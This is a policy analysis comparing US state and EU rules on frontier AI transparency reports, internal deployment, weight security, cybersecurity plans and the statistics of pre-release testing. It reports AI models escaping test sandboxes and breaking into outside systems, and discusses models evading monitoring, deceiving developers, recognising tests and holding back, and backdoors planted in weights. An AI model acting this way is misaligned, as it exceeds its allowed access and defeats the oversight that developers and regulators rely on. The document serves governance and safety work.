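The EU code requires much more than SB 53, under which best practice is optional. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which applies only to models with systemic risk, acknowledge that adequate measures will often mean using at least the state of the art. They may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

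A Model Report begins with a description of the model's design, training, capabilities and tendencies. This description also covers the versions the company will offer and how their risks and safeguards differ. The company must also explain how it intends the model to behave. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, this explanation includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. This lets readers tell whether a strange answer is a malfunction or what the company intended.

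The developer then has to justify the release in the report by explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much safety margin it has allowed, what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, and how it made the decision. It documents its analysis and safeguards and attaches any available reports from outside evaluators. If it used no outside evaluator, it explains why.

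California law and the EU code call for different amounts of detail about a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. A large developer in California could report that it ran the test, that the model stayed below the company's threshold, and that an outside laboratory took part. Under the EU code, it would also describe how the test worked, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, and how uncertain the result is. It would also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the test. An official who read those samples might notice that the model had refused most of the questions, so its low score would show little about its full ability.

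The Model Report is the only one of the four documents that comes close to a safety case, because the company must argue for its conclusion as well as list results. The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, as the manufacturer would under H.R. 7390. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, while the less detailed state reports go to the public.

The code also covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The state laws have no equivalent category for manipulation. Under the code, cyberattack risk includes helping human attackers. Developers must look for other systemic risks too.

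A company should give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model reaches the European market. If the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it delivers an interim version with its justification for release. Like the state deadlines, this rule doesn't guarantee anyone time to study the evidence before release.

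### When a changed model needs a new report

Developers constantly change their models by training them further, connecting them to new tools, or letting them work longer on each problem, and any of these changes can make a model more dangerous. The state laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version but do not define the phrase.

Large developers decide for themselves which modifications are big enough to require disclosure, and their frameworks must explain how they decide. This is better than having no published definition, because the company must follow the definition and critics can object to it before a disputed update is released. But a company could count only large increases in training, which would exempt an update that only gives the model access to laboratory equipment. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not need a framework, so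 they can decide case by case without publishing any criteria.

It is also unclear whether changing the software around a model counts as modifying the model. Suppose a company removes a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses. The weights stay the same, and SB 53 defines a frontier model by how it was trained, so the company could argue that it changed the product but not the model. The risk for users would still have increased, and a report that described the filter as a safeguard would now be misleading.

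The EU code handles this better by tying updates to the company's justification for release. A signatory must revise its Model Report when it has reason to believe that the justification no longer holds, for instance because further training, new tools or more computing power per answer have materially changed what the model can do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the revision before offering the changed model. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities have not changed. Removing the virus filter would require an update if the company had relied partly on the filter when it judged the risk acceptable.

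### Selected customers and open weights

A developer may give a powerful model to a few companies weeks before releasing it to the public. Under SB 53, the report is probably due by the earlier date, because a single paying customer is a third party and the definition of deployment requires neither a minimum number of users nor a public launch.

The exception for outside testers covers any access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A firm that the developer hires to search for weaknesses in the model clearly qualifies. A bank that uses the model to find flaws in its own software is harder to classify, because the bank wants secure software while the developer may mainly want to learn how the model performs. The exception appears to depend on why the developer granted access, which gives the developer some room to call an early release an evaluation. That label would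 be hard to defend if the bank paid the normal price and relied on the results.

Illinois adds "researching" the model to the exempt purposes. This exception would cover a university group that studies how the model reasons, but not a drug company that uses the model for its own research, since the company is researching drugs.

When the developer later opens the model to everyone, it must produce another state report only if it has substantially modified the model. The public version may have different safeguards from the one early customers received, and the original report may describe only the early version. The EU duty begins when the model is first supplied on the European market in the course of business, whether paid or free. A limited release to American customers would therefore require a report under the state laws but not yet in the EU. Once the EU duty applies, the Model Report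 must distinguish the versions and their safeguards.

Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download plainly counts as deployment, and none of the three state laws exempts open-weight models. The AI Act exempts some free and open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

The timing of the report matters more for a model with downloadable weights than for one that runs only on the company's own servers. If a reader finds a serious gap in a report published on release day, the company can withdraw a hosted model or add a filter, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The state laws nevertheless set the same deadline for both, and a company can meet it by publishing the report and the weights at the same time.

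Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, for example to remove its refusals. In California, that person will seldom have to produce a report. The modified model still counts as a frontier model because the calculation includes the original training, but a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer doesn't have to report on a version that someone else made and released. European guidance leaves a similar gap, since it generally treats a modifier as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. The original report is therefore the main chance to examine what people could do with the weights after removing the safeguards, but the state laws don't specifically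 require developers to test for that.

### Models used only inside the company

A model used only by a company's own staff needs no transparency report, but it may still do sensitive work, such as writing the software that trains the next model, generating training data, or helping run safety tests. If the model pursued goals its developer did not intend, or if an intruder had tampered with it, it could corrupt that work before any customer saw the result.

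California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. A company may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing, so it could choose yearly summaries and leave the state to argue that a year is unreasonable. New York and Illinois have nearly the same rule, except that the receiving office must agree to a different schedule. The summaries are confidential in all three states.

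The word "any" leaves another gap, because a company that assessed nothing during the quarter arguably has nothing to summarize. The company must write and follow a framework describing how it assesses internal risks, but that framework could provide for assessments only once a year.

The statutes also do not prescribe what the summaries should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes contents for them, covering any model that does privileged work such as AI research, training-data generation or the upkeep of core systems, even if customers can use the same model. This makes sense because the danger comes from the model's access inside the company, which selling it to the public does not reduce.

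| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal model relates to public ones; scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; the share of internal computing it uses; where its abilities exceed those of public models |
| Usage | Which tasks it performs; how long it works without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
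| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors and restricts it; whether testers have tried to make it evade the monitoring; how it scores on tests for unwanted behaviour |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; who has access; what staff do when they see worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its rules |

Some of these disclosures carry risks. Reporting a sudden rise in the computing power a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy and lead competitors to speed up. A detailed description of the monitoring could help an attacker, or the model itself, avoid it. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing general summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. They concede that confidentiality won't help a company whose real worry is that the regulator will find its practices inadequate.

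For companies that balk at the full list, four disclosures are singled out as the most useful for the least burden: the behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models are more capable than its public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. The last is perhaps the most revealing, because a company can truthfully claim strong human oversight in general terms, but would find that claim harder to defend if it also had to report that experts reviewed only a tenth of the changes.

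Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic, which reported that its staff widely used the Claude Mythos Preview model late in its development, after a 24-hour period of stress-testing. A regulator could ask what the tests were and what result would have stopped the rollout.

The researchers would have companies report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but on that schedule alone a company could start using a much stronger model internally the day after filing and not tell officials for three months. The researchers have not settled what counts as a significant change. One option they discuss is to require a report whenever a change invalidates the company's existing safety case, with a longer report for a larger increase in risk. They would also require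 a report of any new privileged use, even if the company thinks its existing safety case still covers it.

They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic for confidential summaries, since the record can expose a false claim only if someone obtains contrary evidence, and outsiders cannot test a model they cannot access.

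The EU code also partly covers internal use. A Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is not due until the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may learn about months of internal use only afterwards, and may never receive a report on a model the company does not release.

### Start dates and the lack of approval

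Many duties under the Illinois Act, including the framework requirement, begin a year after it takes effect, according to the National Law Review, a legal news service. The clause on transparency reports has no separate date, so those reports appear to be due from January 2027, before Illinois requires the framework on which the risk summaries depend. This should matter little in practice, because large developers will already need frameworks in California and New York.

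The European Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

None of the three state transparency reports needs approval before release. New York came closest to legally restricting release itself. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have applied that prohibition, with no approval procedure, but the amendment removed it. The New York State Assembly text lets the new state office consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as having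 companies submit their frameworks, but does not mention approving models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds; model must have a link to New York | Same thresholds as California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; Model Report only for signatories |
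| Trigger | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same | Placing a model on the EU market; updates when the justification for release weakens |
| Deadline | Before or at deployment | Same | Same | By market placement; full report up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Contents for every covered developer | Seven basic items, including release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Same | Same | Full Model Report from signatories: model description, test evidence, safeguards and justification for release |
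| Additions for large developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, results, outside involvement and other framework steps | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | No separate revenue tier |
| Internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York | Described in the Model Report |
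| Start of reporting duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Approval needed before release | No | No | No | No |

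## Cybersecurity plans

A safety report describes a system as its maker built and tested it, so the test results are a poor guide to the danger if an attacker can later take control of the system, alter it or copy it. Lawmakers have therefore paired safety reports with written cybersecurity plans, which explain how a developer prevents, detects and responds to attacks. An AI developer's plan mainly protects the model weights, whereas a vehicle maker's mainly protects the car's controls. Several incidents in 2026 added a second task for AI developers, stopping the model itself from breaking into other people's systems.

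### What the vehicle bills required

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that exchange messages over an internal network. The one that controls the brakes may act on any correctly formatted message without verifying its source. In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, hacked a Jeep Cherokee through its cellular connection and disabled the transmission while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An attack on a driverless car could be worse, because there may be nobody inside who can take over, and one flaw in shared software could expose a whole fleet.

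Section 5 of H.R. 3388, the bill that the House passed in 2017, would have barred a manufacturer from selling an automated vehicle unless it had developed a cybersecurity plan. The ban extended to cars with only partial automation. The plan had to contain:

- a written policy on detecting and responding to attacks, intrusions and false control commands, with one process for finding and reducing foreseeable weaknesses and another for preventive and corrective action
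- the name of a person responsible for managing cybersecurity
- a process for limiting access to the driving system
- a process for training and supervising employees, with controls on their own access to the driving system

Section 5 did not require a manufacturer to file its plan or show that the plan worked. NHTSA could have fined a company for having no plan, but a company with a well-written plan would have complied even if its car was easy to hack. The agency could still have ordered a recall if the weakness amounted to a safety defect.

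Section 14 of the Senate's AV START Act would have gone a little further by requiring manufacturers to carry out their written cybersecurity plans as well as develop them. A company that promised to monitor its fleet for intrusions but did not would have broken the law. Cybersecurity was also one of the nine subjects in the bill's safety evaluation report, so the department would have received an account of it before the vehicle went on sale.

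The 2026 bill, H.R. 7390, keeps the core of the House plan. The manufacturer must have a written policy for detecting and responding to attacks, a process for identifying, assessing and reducing foreseeable risks, and a process for preventive and corrective action, which includes incident response plans and systems that detect and block intruders. The bill drops the requirements for a responsible person, limits on access and staff training. It also confines the two processes to risks "related to motor vehicle safety", so they would probably not cover the theft of passengers' travel records by someone who didn't touch the controls.

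H.R. 7390 requires the safety case to include only "a description of" the cybersecurity plan, so NHTSA might receive just a summary if it asked for the safety case. The bill also allows the systems that guard the controls to work "through testing or monitoring", so a manufacturer could apparently rely on monitoring and never commission a trial attack.

### UN Regulation No. 155

Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, check vehicle manufacturers' cybersecurity plans. In the first of two stages, the approval authority or its technical service audits the company's cybersecurity management system. The audit covers how the company finds and handles risks, including those from suppliers, when designing and building a vehicle and after selling it. A company that passes receives a certificate valid for up to three years.

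The manufacturer then needs approval for each type of vehicle. It supplies a risk assessment for that type and shows how it has dealt with the risks, including the many listed in the regulation, such as forged messages and tampered software updates. The authority or technical service tests a sample vehicle to verify that it has the documented protections, concentrating on the highest risks. If the protections are missing, the authority must refuse approval. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on the attacks it has detected and on whether its protections still work.

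If a manufacturer writes that its cars reject unsigned software updates, that statement would help satisfy H.R. 3388 or H.R. 7390. Under the UN regulation, a tester could check the claim by trying to install an unsigned update.

The regulation has changed what companies sell. The EU applied it to new types of car from July 2022 and to every new car from July 2024. Porsche withdrew its petrol-engined Macan from the EU market in 2024 because it judged that updating the car's older electronics would cost too much. This shows that the rule binds manufacturers, and there is no comparable evidence for the American bills. It does not show that approved cars suffer fewer successful attacks. Testers examine a sample of the protections for a limited time, so they can miss flaws, and a single missed flaw may be enough for an attacker to succeed.

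### Guarding the weights

Weights are computer files, so a thief can copy them without the developer noticing. As with published weights, nobody can recall the copies or stop their holder from removing the model's refusals. An attacker could also alter the weights, for example to plant a behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular phrase.

Outsiders who want to steal a model's weights must first get into the developer's systems, perhaps through a stolen password, an unknown software flaw or a careless supplier. Researchers and engineers need some access to the weights to do their jobs, and a criminal group or foreign government could bribe or threaten one of them. Defences against outsiders do little to stop such a person, so a developer also has to limit how many people can access the weights, monitor what they do, and prevent any one of them from moving a copy alone.

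In California, a large frontier developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to AGORA's copy of the law. Frameworks in New York and Illinois must cover the same subject. None of the three laws sets a minimum strength for the defences. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't need a framework, so they don't have to describe their security, although their weights would be just as useful to a thief.

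Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53's treatment of security as "partial" because the law doesn't specify a threat model (which attackers the defences should stop) or require red teaming. No part of the law receives a higher rating. The ratings depend on the analysis's own principles, but both omissions are plain from the statute.

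The vagueness was partly deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Security methods change quickly, so a detailed list in a statute would soon be out of date. But the flexibility also gives companies a reason to make vague promises in their own frameworks, because a precise promise exposes them to penalties while a vague one is almost impossible to break.

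The state might not hear about a theft either. SB 53 counts unauthorized access to model weights, or copying of them, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a developer discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, it would not have to report the theft on that ground until someone had been hurt, and it would then have 15 days to do so.

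European law requires frontier developers to secure their models as well as describe their security. Under the AI Act, every developer of a model with systemic risk must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whether or not it has signed the code of practice. Signatories must also set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must protect the model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

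In the Model Report, the developer states its security goal, describes its defences and explains how they meet the goal. An official can therefore object that the goal is too low or that the defences fall short of it. A Californian official who reads a general description of "practices" cannot compare them with a stated goal unless the company has volunteered one.

### Levels that an auditor can test

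*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that the defences would probably stop, and the report roughly describes that attacker's resources.

| Security level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
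| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer could commit in its plan to securing a model's weights at level 3 from a certain date. One way for an auditor to check this is to compare the company's defences with the measures that Nevo and colleagues list for that level, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and restricting the software through which staff use them. This is fairly quick, but it can miss a measure that is in place but badly configured.

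Alternatively, an auditor could test the claim of level 3 by hiring ten professionals to spend several months trying to steal a harmless decoy file, which the company guards exactly as it guards the weights. The claim is false if they succeed and more believable if they fail, although another team might have done better.

This second method stops working near the top of the scale. Nobody can hire 1,000 people with the skills of a major intelligence service to test one company, so an auditor assessing a claim of level 5 has to rely on judgement and lists of measures. Nevo and colleagues doubted that a company could reach that level without a government's help.

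The resource figures also go out of date. They are from 2024, before AI models could find and exploit unknown software flaws on the scale seen in 2026. A budget of $1 million now buys more attacking ability, so a company that passed a level 3 test in 2024 might fail a new one with the same defenses. A plan that states a level should therefore also give the date of the last test.

Some companies have already tied their frameworks to such levels. Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level based on RAND's for each of its danger thresholds. Anthropic's framework has its own standard, which defines which attackers are in scope. Anthropic revised that standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, about a week before first applying it to a model. The revision drew criticism, which was possible only because the earlier version was specific enough for outsiders to notice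 the change.

### Keeping a model within its limits

All of these plans assume that the attacker is a person and the AI system is the target. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The models had gone beyond the access their developers gave them for testing, and nobody had stolen any weights.

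Securing a model's weights helps only a little in preventing the model from attacking outside computers. It may stop the model from copying itself to one, which the EU code treats as a form of insider threat, but the model can still send commands to someone else's server without moving its weights. To prevent this, a developer has to decide in advance which systems the model may reach during training and testing, block access to the rest, monitor what the model does, and be able to stop it quickly. Automated vehicle testing has no close equivalent to this risk, because a test vehicle doesn't look for weaknesses in other companies' computers.

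SB 53 only partly covers the problem. A framework must describe how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. But this duty concerns only catastrophic risk, and a break-in that exposed one company's data would normally do far too little harm to count. It is also unclear whether a model in training or under evaluation is in "internal use". A model partway through training may not yet count as a frontier model either, because it becomes one only once its training has passed the computing threshold.

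The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the July incident triggered none of the law's disclosure rules. The statute's text largely supports this. Three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident require physical injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could have argued that the incident met this condition, but OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report.

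### OpenAI's proposal

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend the law. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company said developers should have to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development so that models cannot get around internal controls.

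The first request covers only incidents that OpenAI defined as conduct that could both get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. A model that broke into a hospital's network and shut it down without reading any records would apparently not qualify. The request is for monitoring, and the quoted wording doesn't oblige a developer to tell anyone what the monitoring finds. The second request is broader, but a court would need some standard to decide whether a company had met it.

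The most prominent objection was that stricter rules would protect OpenAI from competition. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning of a "moat" around established firms. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards required substantial engineering and computing power and delayed research. Kimura accepted that the safeguards might be necessary.

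The concern about small firms seems premature because SB 53 already exempts them from its framework requirements. The concern would become serious if California extended the new requirements to every frontier developer.

Press accounts presented the proposal as a reversal. OpenAI had opposed the bill vetoed in 2024, but its position on SB 53 is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against the law in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) points out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom argued for harmonized rules without naming SB 53, and calls the new position a change of emphasis. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, mocked the company's claim to have supported the law but welcomed the proposal itself. He wrote that policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before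 release.

Quick action was unlikely because California's legislature ended its session on 31 August, ten days after the request, according to Mondaq's *California's 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026). In November, a panel convened by Newsom proposed going well beyond the request. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training and before release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident.

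The panel also recommends that licensed outside organisations turn the state's security standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California's approach would then resemble the UN's approach to cars more than the state's current law. The recommendations have no legal force, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

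### Commitments that can turn out false

A cybersecurity plan's usefulness depends largely on whether anyone could tell if the company broke it. If a company promises only "industry-leading security", almost no event, even a theft, would show that it had broken its promise. The commitments below are examples, and their figures are illustrative.

| Subject | Statement that is hard to disprove | Commitment that an auditor could find false | How to check |
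|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | "We protect weights with industry-leading security" | Ten hired professionals cannot steal a decoy within three months | Hire them |
| Insiders | "We limit access to staff who need it" | No more than 40 people can reach the weights, and none can copy them alone | Inspect permissions and have an authorized employee attempt a copy |
| The model's own actions | "We test models in secure environments" | A model under test can reach only the systems on a written list | Inspect network records and try to reach an unlisted system |
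| Shutdown | "We can intervene when necessary" | Staff can stop every running copy of an internal model within 30 minutes | Hold an unannounced drill |

A company that publishes the number of people with access to its weights also tells foreign intelligence services how many people they could target, so companies would have to give some figures to an auditor or regulator in confidence. Companies may also commit to numbers that they already meet. A limit of 40 people does little for security if 12 would be enough, so someone outside the company has to be able to challenge the limit.

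A further difficulty with the third row is that a developer can only test its barriers against escape routes its engineers have thought of, and the July models found a software flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. An isolated environment that passes every test may still fail against a more capable model. This is a reason for developers to commit to detection as well as prevention in their plans, for instance by promising that monitoring will detect contact with an unlisted system within a set number of minutes. An engineer can test that promise by deliberately making such contact, without knowing which flaw a future model might use.

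The plan should also state what the company will do after a failure. It could commit the company to halting a training run whenever the model reaches an unlisted system, and to restarting it only after someone outside the team has confirmed that the route is closed. The records would include when the model reached the system, when the run stopped and who approved the restart.

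## What tests before release can show

A test result describes what one version of a system did under certain conditions. The decision to release the system depends on how it will behave later, with people who weren't part of the tests. A safety report therefore needs to explain why the test results are evidence about that later behavior. If the explanation is weak, even good test results may not support a release.

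### A safety case, step by step

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: the objective, which is the claim the developer wants to establish; the scope, which is the conditions under which the claim holds; the argument; and its evidence. They expect early AI safety cases to rely on an "inability argument", which is the argument that a model is safe because it cannot cause a catastrophe, even if someone tries to use it for one.

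The table applies this structure to an imaginary model that anyone can use through its developer's website.

| Part | What the developer writes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk that someone will use it to make a biological weapon | The developer never defines "unacceptable", or defines it leniently |
| Scope | The claim covers this version, on our own servers, for one year | Someone steals the weights, or new tools make the model more capable |
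| Argument, step 1 | An untrained attacker would need the model's help with at least one of five laboratory tasks | The experts who chose the tasks missed another route |
| Argument, step 2 | The model gives too little help with any of the five to matter | Small amounts of help with several tasks add up |
| Evidence | The model scored below our danger threshold on each task, and outside testers could not raise the scores | The testers prompted it badly, it refused to answer, or it recognized the test and held back |

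A reviewer has to check whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the main one, and whether the evidence supports those smaller claims. These checks need different expertise. A biologist can judge whether the five tasks cover the likely routes to a weapon, but may not know whether the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a numerical objective under which a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No developer could measure such a rate by running the model and counting such events. Developers have to estimate it from what the model can do, so the estimate depends heavily on expert judgement about which abilities matter.

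The sketch also includes a safety margin. The developer assumes that users will get more out of the model over the next year through better prompts and supporting software, and that someone may train it further. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

An inability argument stops working once a model can do the dangerous tasks. The developer must then argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model can be trusted not to cause harm. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established way to support either argument. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners think they do. Critics in those industries complain that safety cases give false assurance, which is also a danger with the ones H.R. 7390 would require from vehicle makers.

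### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely, so the developer can rule out high rates. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is

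*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a model has no failures in 3,000 test trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the model, that result is compatible with as many as 100,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the developer cannot know that from this test.

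| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible, at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

Whether an upper bound on the failure rate is low enough depends on the kind of failure. A developer might accept 3,000 rude replies a day, but not 3,000 sets of usable instructions for a weapon.

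The formula also assumes that each trial provides new information. If a developer asks 300 questions ten times each and the model nearly always answers a repeated question the same way, the 3,000 answers provide little more information than 300 trials would, and the bound is closer to 1%. The formula assumes perfect scoring too, so the bound doubles if an automatic grader misses half of all failures.

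A small sample of test runs can easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the live systems of outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, and at that rate a batch of 3,000 runs would contain no incident about 94% of the time. This estimate is rough because Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment and such incidents probably cluster.

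A failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. If a model has no failures in 50 runs, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%, compared with about 0.06% if it has none in 5,000. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. It reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned in an update that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

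### The same limit for cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to automated vehicles. American road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

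That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the fleet's true death rate equalled that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. More common harms are easier to study. Reported injuries occur about 70 times as often as deaths, so the formula requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. A company could drive that far before launch, though a real fleet would probably injure someone over that distance.

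*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that RAND and others relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. This does not affect the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the bell curve. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, makes the better objection that every developer of a car takes many precautions, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence engineers already had. This is a good reason to require a safety case as well as a mileage figure, but engineers also need evidence for their earlier confidence.

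AI developers can run trials far more cheaply than carmakers, and a few thousand conversations may take only minutes, but these trials cannot rule out very rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss it, but at 100 million conversations a day it would happen about ten times a day.

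### How test conditions differ from use

The 3/*n* bound applies only to conversations like those in the test. Testers often write difficult or provocative questions to make a model fail. This helps them find weaknesses but does not show how often ordinary users will encounter those weaknesses. A 10% failure rate on such questions could correspond to almost any rate in real use.

Williams and colleagues used real conversations to estimate, before release, how often a new model would fail. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted the failures among the new replies. With this method, a developer doesn't have to guess what users will ask. But people may use a more capable model for tasks they never gave the old one, and the old conversations won't include those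 tasks.

The method is also harder to apply to models that act on other systems. A model that edits files or sends network requests needs something to respond to it, and letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. OpenAI's researchers had another model imitate the responses, using copies of the original code and records of past responses. When a third model was shown a real session and an imitated one, it did no better than chance at picking the real one. Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, but the researchers got useful, though less accurate, predictions from a public collection of chats.

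Weak prompting can make a dangerous model look harmless. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester phrased the request badly, gave it too little time or withheld a useful tool. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts chosen because they brought out an ability well in one model could yield near-chance results in another. After release, millions of users will try their own prompts, and some will do better than the testers. Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. To measure ability, testers can use a version of the model that does not refuse, or count every refusal as a success to get a cautious upper estimate.

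Safeguards also make results hard to compare. OpenAI compared Astra's 0% with 48% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but specified that it tested Sol without the safeguards used in the public product. A reader who took 48% as the public product's rate would probably overestimate the risk. It is more dangerous to treat a good result with every filter on as evidence about a version without them. Astra needs separate results for two versions. The Next Web (2026) reports that the released version refuses to write working demonstrations of software attacks, but that OpenAI plans to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests.

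### Models that recognize tests

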